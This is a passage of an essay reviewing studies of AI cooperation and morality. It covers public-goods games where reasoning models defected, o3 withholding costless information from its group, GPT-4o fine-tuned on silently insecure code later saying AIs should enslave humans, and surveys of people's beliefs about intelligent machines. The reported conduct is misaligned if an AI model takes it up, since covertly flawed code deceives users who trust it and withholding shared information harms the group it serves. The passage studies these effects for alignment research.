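| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

Reasoning nearly ended cooperation in the OpenAI and Google models but barely reduced it in Claude. Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o alone with longer reasoning, which rules out differences between products as the cause of the change they found. GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and 33 per cent after 15 steps of reasoning. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to ensure its self-interest, so the steps may have changed its aim as well as how long it reasoned.

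The more selfish models also earned less as a group. Over ten rounds, groups of four o1 models earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of GPT-4o. In repeated games between people, by contrast, more intelligent players had cooperated more because they worked out that it would benefit them.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round. Players could join a group whose members rewarded or punished one another. On average, the four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens and the reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6. Yet one reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more when set to reason more, rising from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The results at the high setting varied widely, but extra reasoning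 did not appear to make this model more selfish.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models behaved much alike in games of coordination and strategy, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size, its generation or whether it reasoned. Over several generations, OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, while Google's models became more so. Training on similar text apparently gave the models similar strategic skills but did not make them equally cooperative.

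A model that cooperates often may still be doing so as a means to something else. In the last of ten rounds, when a partner can no longer retaliate, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most of the earlier rounds but never in the last. Claude may treat cooperation as an end in itself, as Affonso suggests, or it may not have taken into account that its partner could no longer retaliate. Affonso ran the strongest models only once in each set-up, so their exact rates are uncertain.

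Some models fail to help others even when they could do so at no loss to themselves. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment in which ten copies of a model each held information that the others needed. The copies lost nothing by sharing it, and all were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the possible output, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 per cent. When software shared the information automatically, o3 reached 95 per cent, so it could do the rest of the task. It had often withheld information although it gained nothing by doing so. Across the eight models tested, general capability was almost unrelated to the group's output.

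### Flawed code and broad hostility

In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and their colleagues showed how easily a model's apparent values can change. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws without mentioning them. Afterwards, when asked about matters unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. The same code had no such effect when the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class.

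The apparent intention behind the code therefore mattered more than the code itself. Perhaps the model had learned from human writing what kind of character deceives people who trust it, and the new training led it to act like that character in other situations too.

The hostile model could still write code and hold a conversation, so its good behaviour had not depended on an ability it later lost. This weakens the hope that a capable system will be hard to corrupt. Railton suggested that engineers could not easily remove a system's moral abilities without damaging its other abilities, but this model may still have known right from wrong and just stopped acting on that knowledge.

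The experiment also suggests that a model's values are linked, since training in one kind of bad behaviour produced several others. Researchers at OpenAI reported later in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a model's good behaviour.

### Inferring morality from intelligence

Many people seem to assume that a more intelligent machine will be more moral. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies of this assumption, with 3,895 participants. In one, 695 people in Britain read about a man, Tom, or a machine, OmegaAI, that experts had supposedly rated very high or very low in intelligence or morality. Participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when they were described as highly intelligent. In another study, of 739 people, about half read about a breakthrough that rapidly made Tom or OmegaAI more intelligent,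 and the rest read about one that rapidly increased morality instead. The jump in intelligence raised expectations of the machine's morality more than the man's, by about 0.9 points on a seven-point scale.

These answers could be sensible, since a more intelligent machine might well understand morality better. Three further studies therefore defined intelligence only as skill at achieving goals, with separate questions about moral understanding and the motivation to help others and avoid harm. Participants expected a more intelligent machine to have more of both, but in the study of 739 people, greater intelligence did not make the machine seem less dangerous.

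These findings concern people's beliefs about machines, which may be roughly right for now. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable models agree more with human moral judgements. They attribute this to deliberate training, so a person who trusts a model because it is clever could be badly wrong about a clever model that nobody had trained to behave well. The studies also give a reason to be wary of the intuition that any advanced mind would be kind, since people may be applying to machines a habit from judging each other.

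### Minds without human teachers

Wang and colleagues could not test models from before the second stage of training, so they could not tell whether human writing or human trainers had produced the preferences they found. An octopus lineage that became intelligent without contact with humans would have been shaped by neither. The agreement among models is therefore weak evidence of what such octopuses would value.

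GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in Affonso's games, although it coordinated and planned about as well as the other models. Those skills therefore do not guarantee cooperation, even in a system trained on a great deal of human writing. Someone who believes that reasoning leads to kindness can reply that no model has yet reflected for long on what to value, and that a much better reasoner might come to value different things. The experiments cannot rule this out, because they test how models pursue a task over a few minutes or rounds and give them little reason to question their aims.

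Training on human writing may not be enough to give a machine human motives. The philosopher Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, takes seriously the worry that current training produces a mix of strange drives that merely happen to earn high ratings. He thinks a machine with such drives might still follow instructions safely. But its good behaviour would not then be evidence that it shared our values.

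To learn more about minds that humans haven't taught, researchers would need to train artificial agents without human text or ratings, in a world where some agents were too weak to help or threaten the others. If the best planners regularly came to protect the weak agents, though doing so left them worse off, that would be much better evidence for convergence than anything a language model has done.
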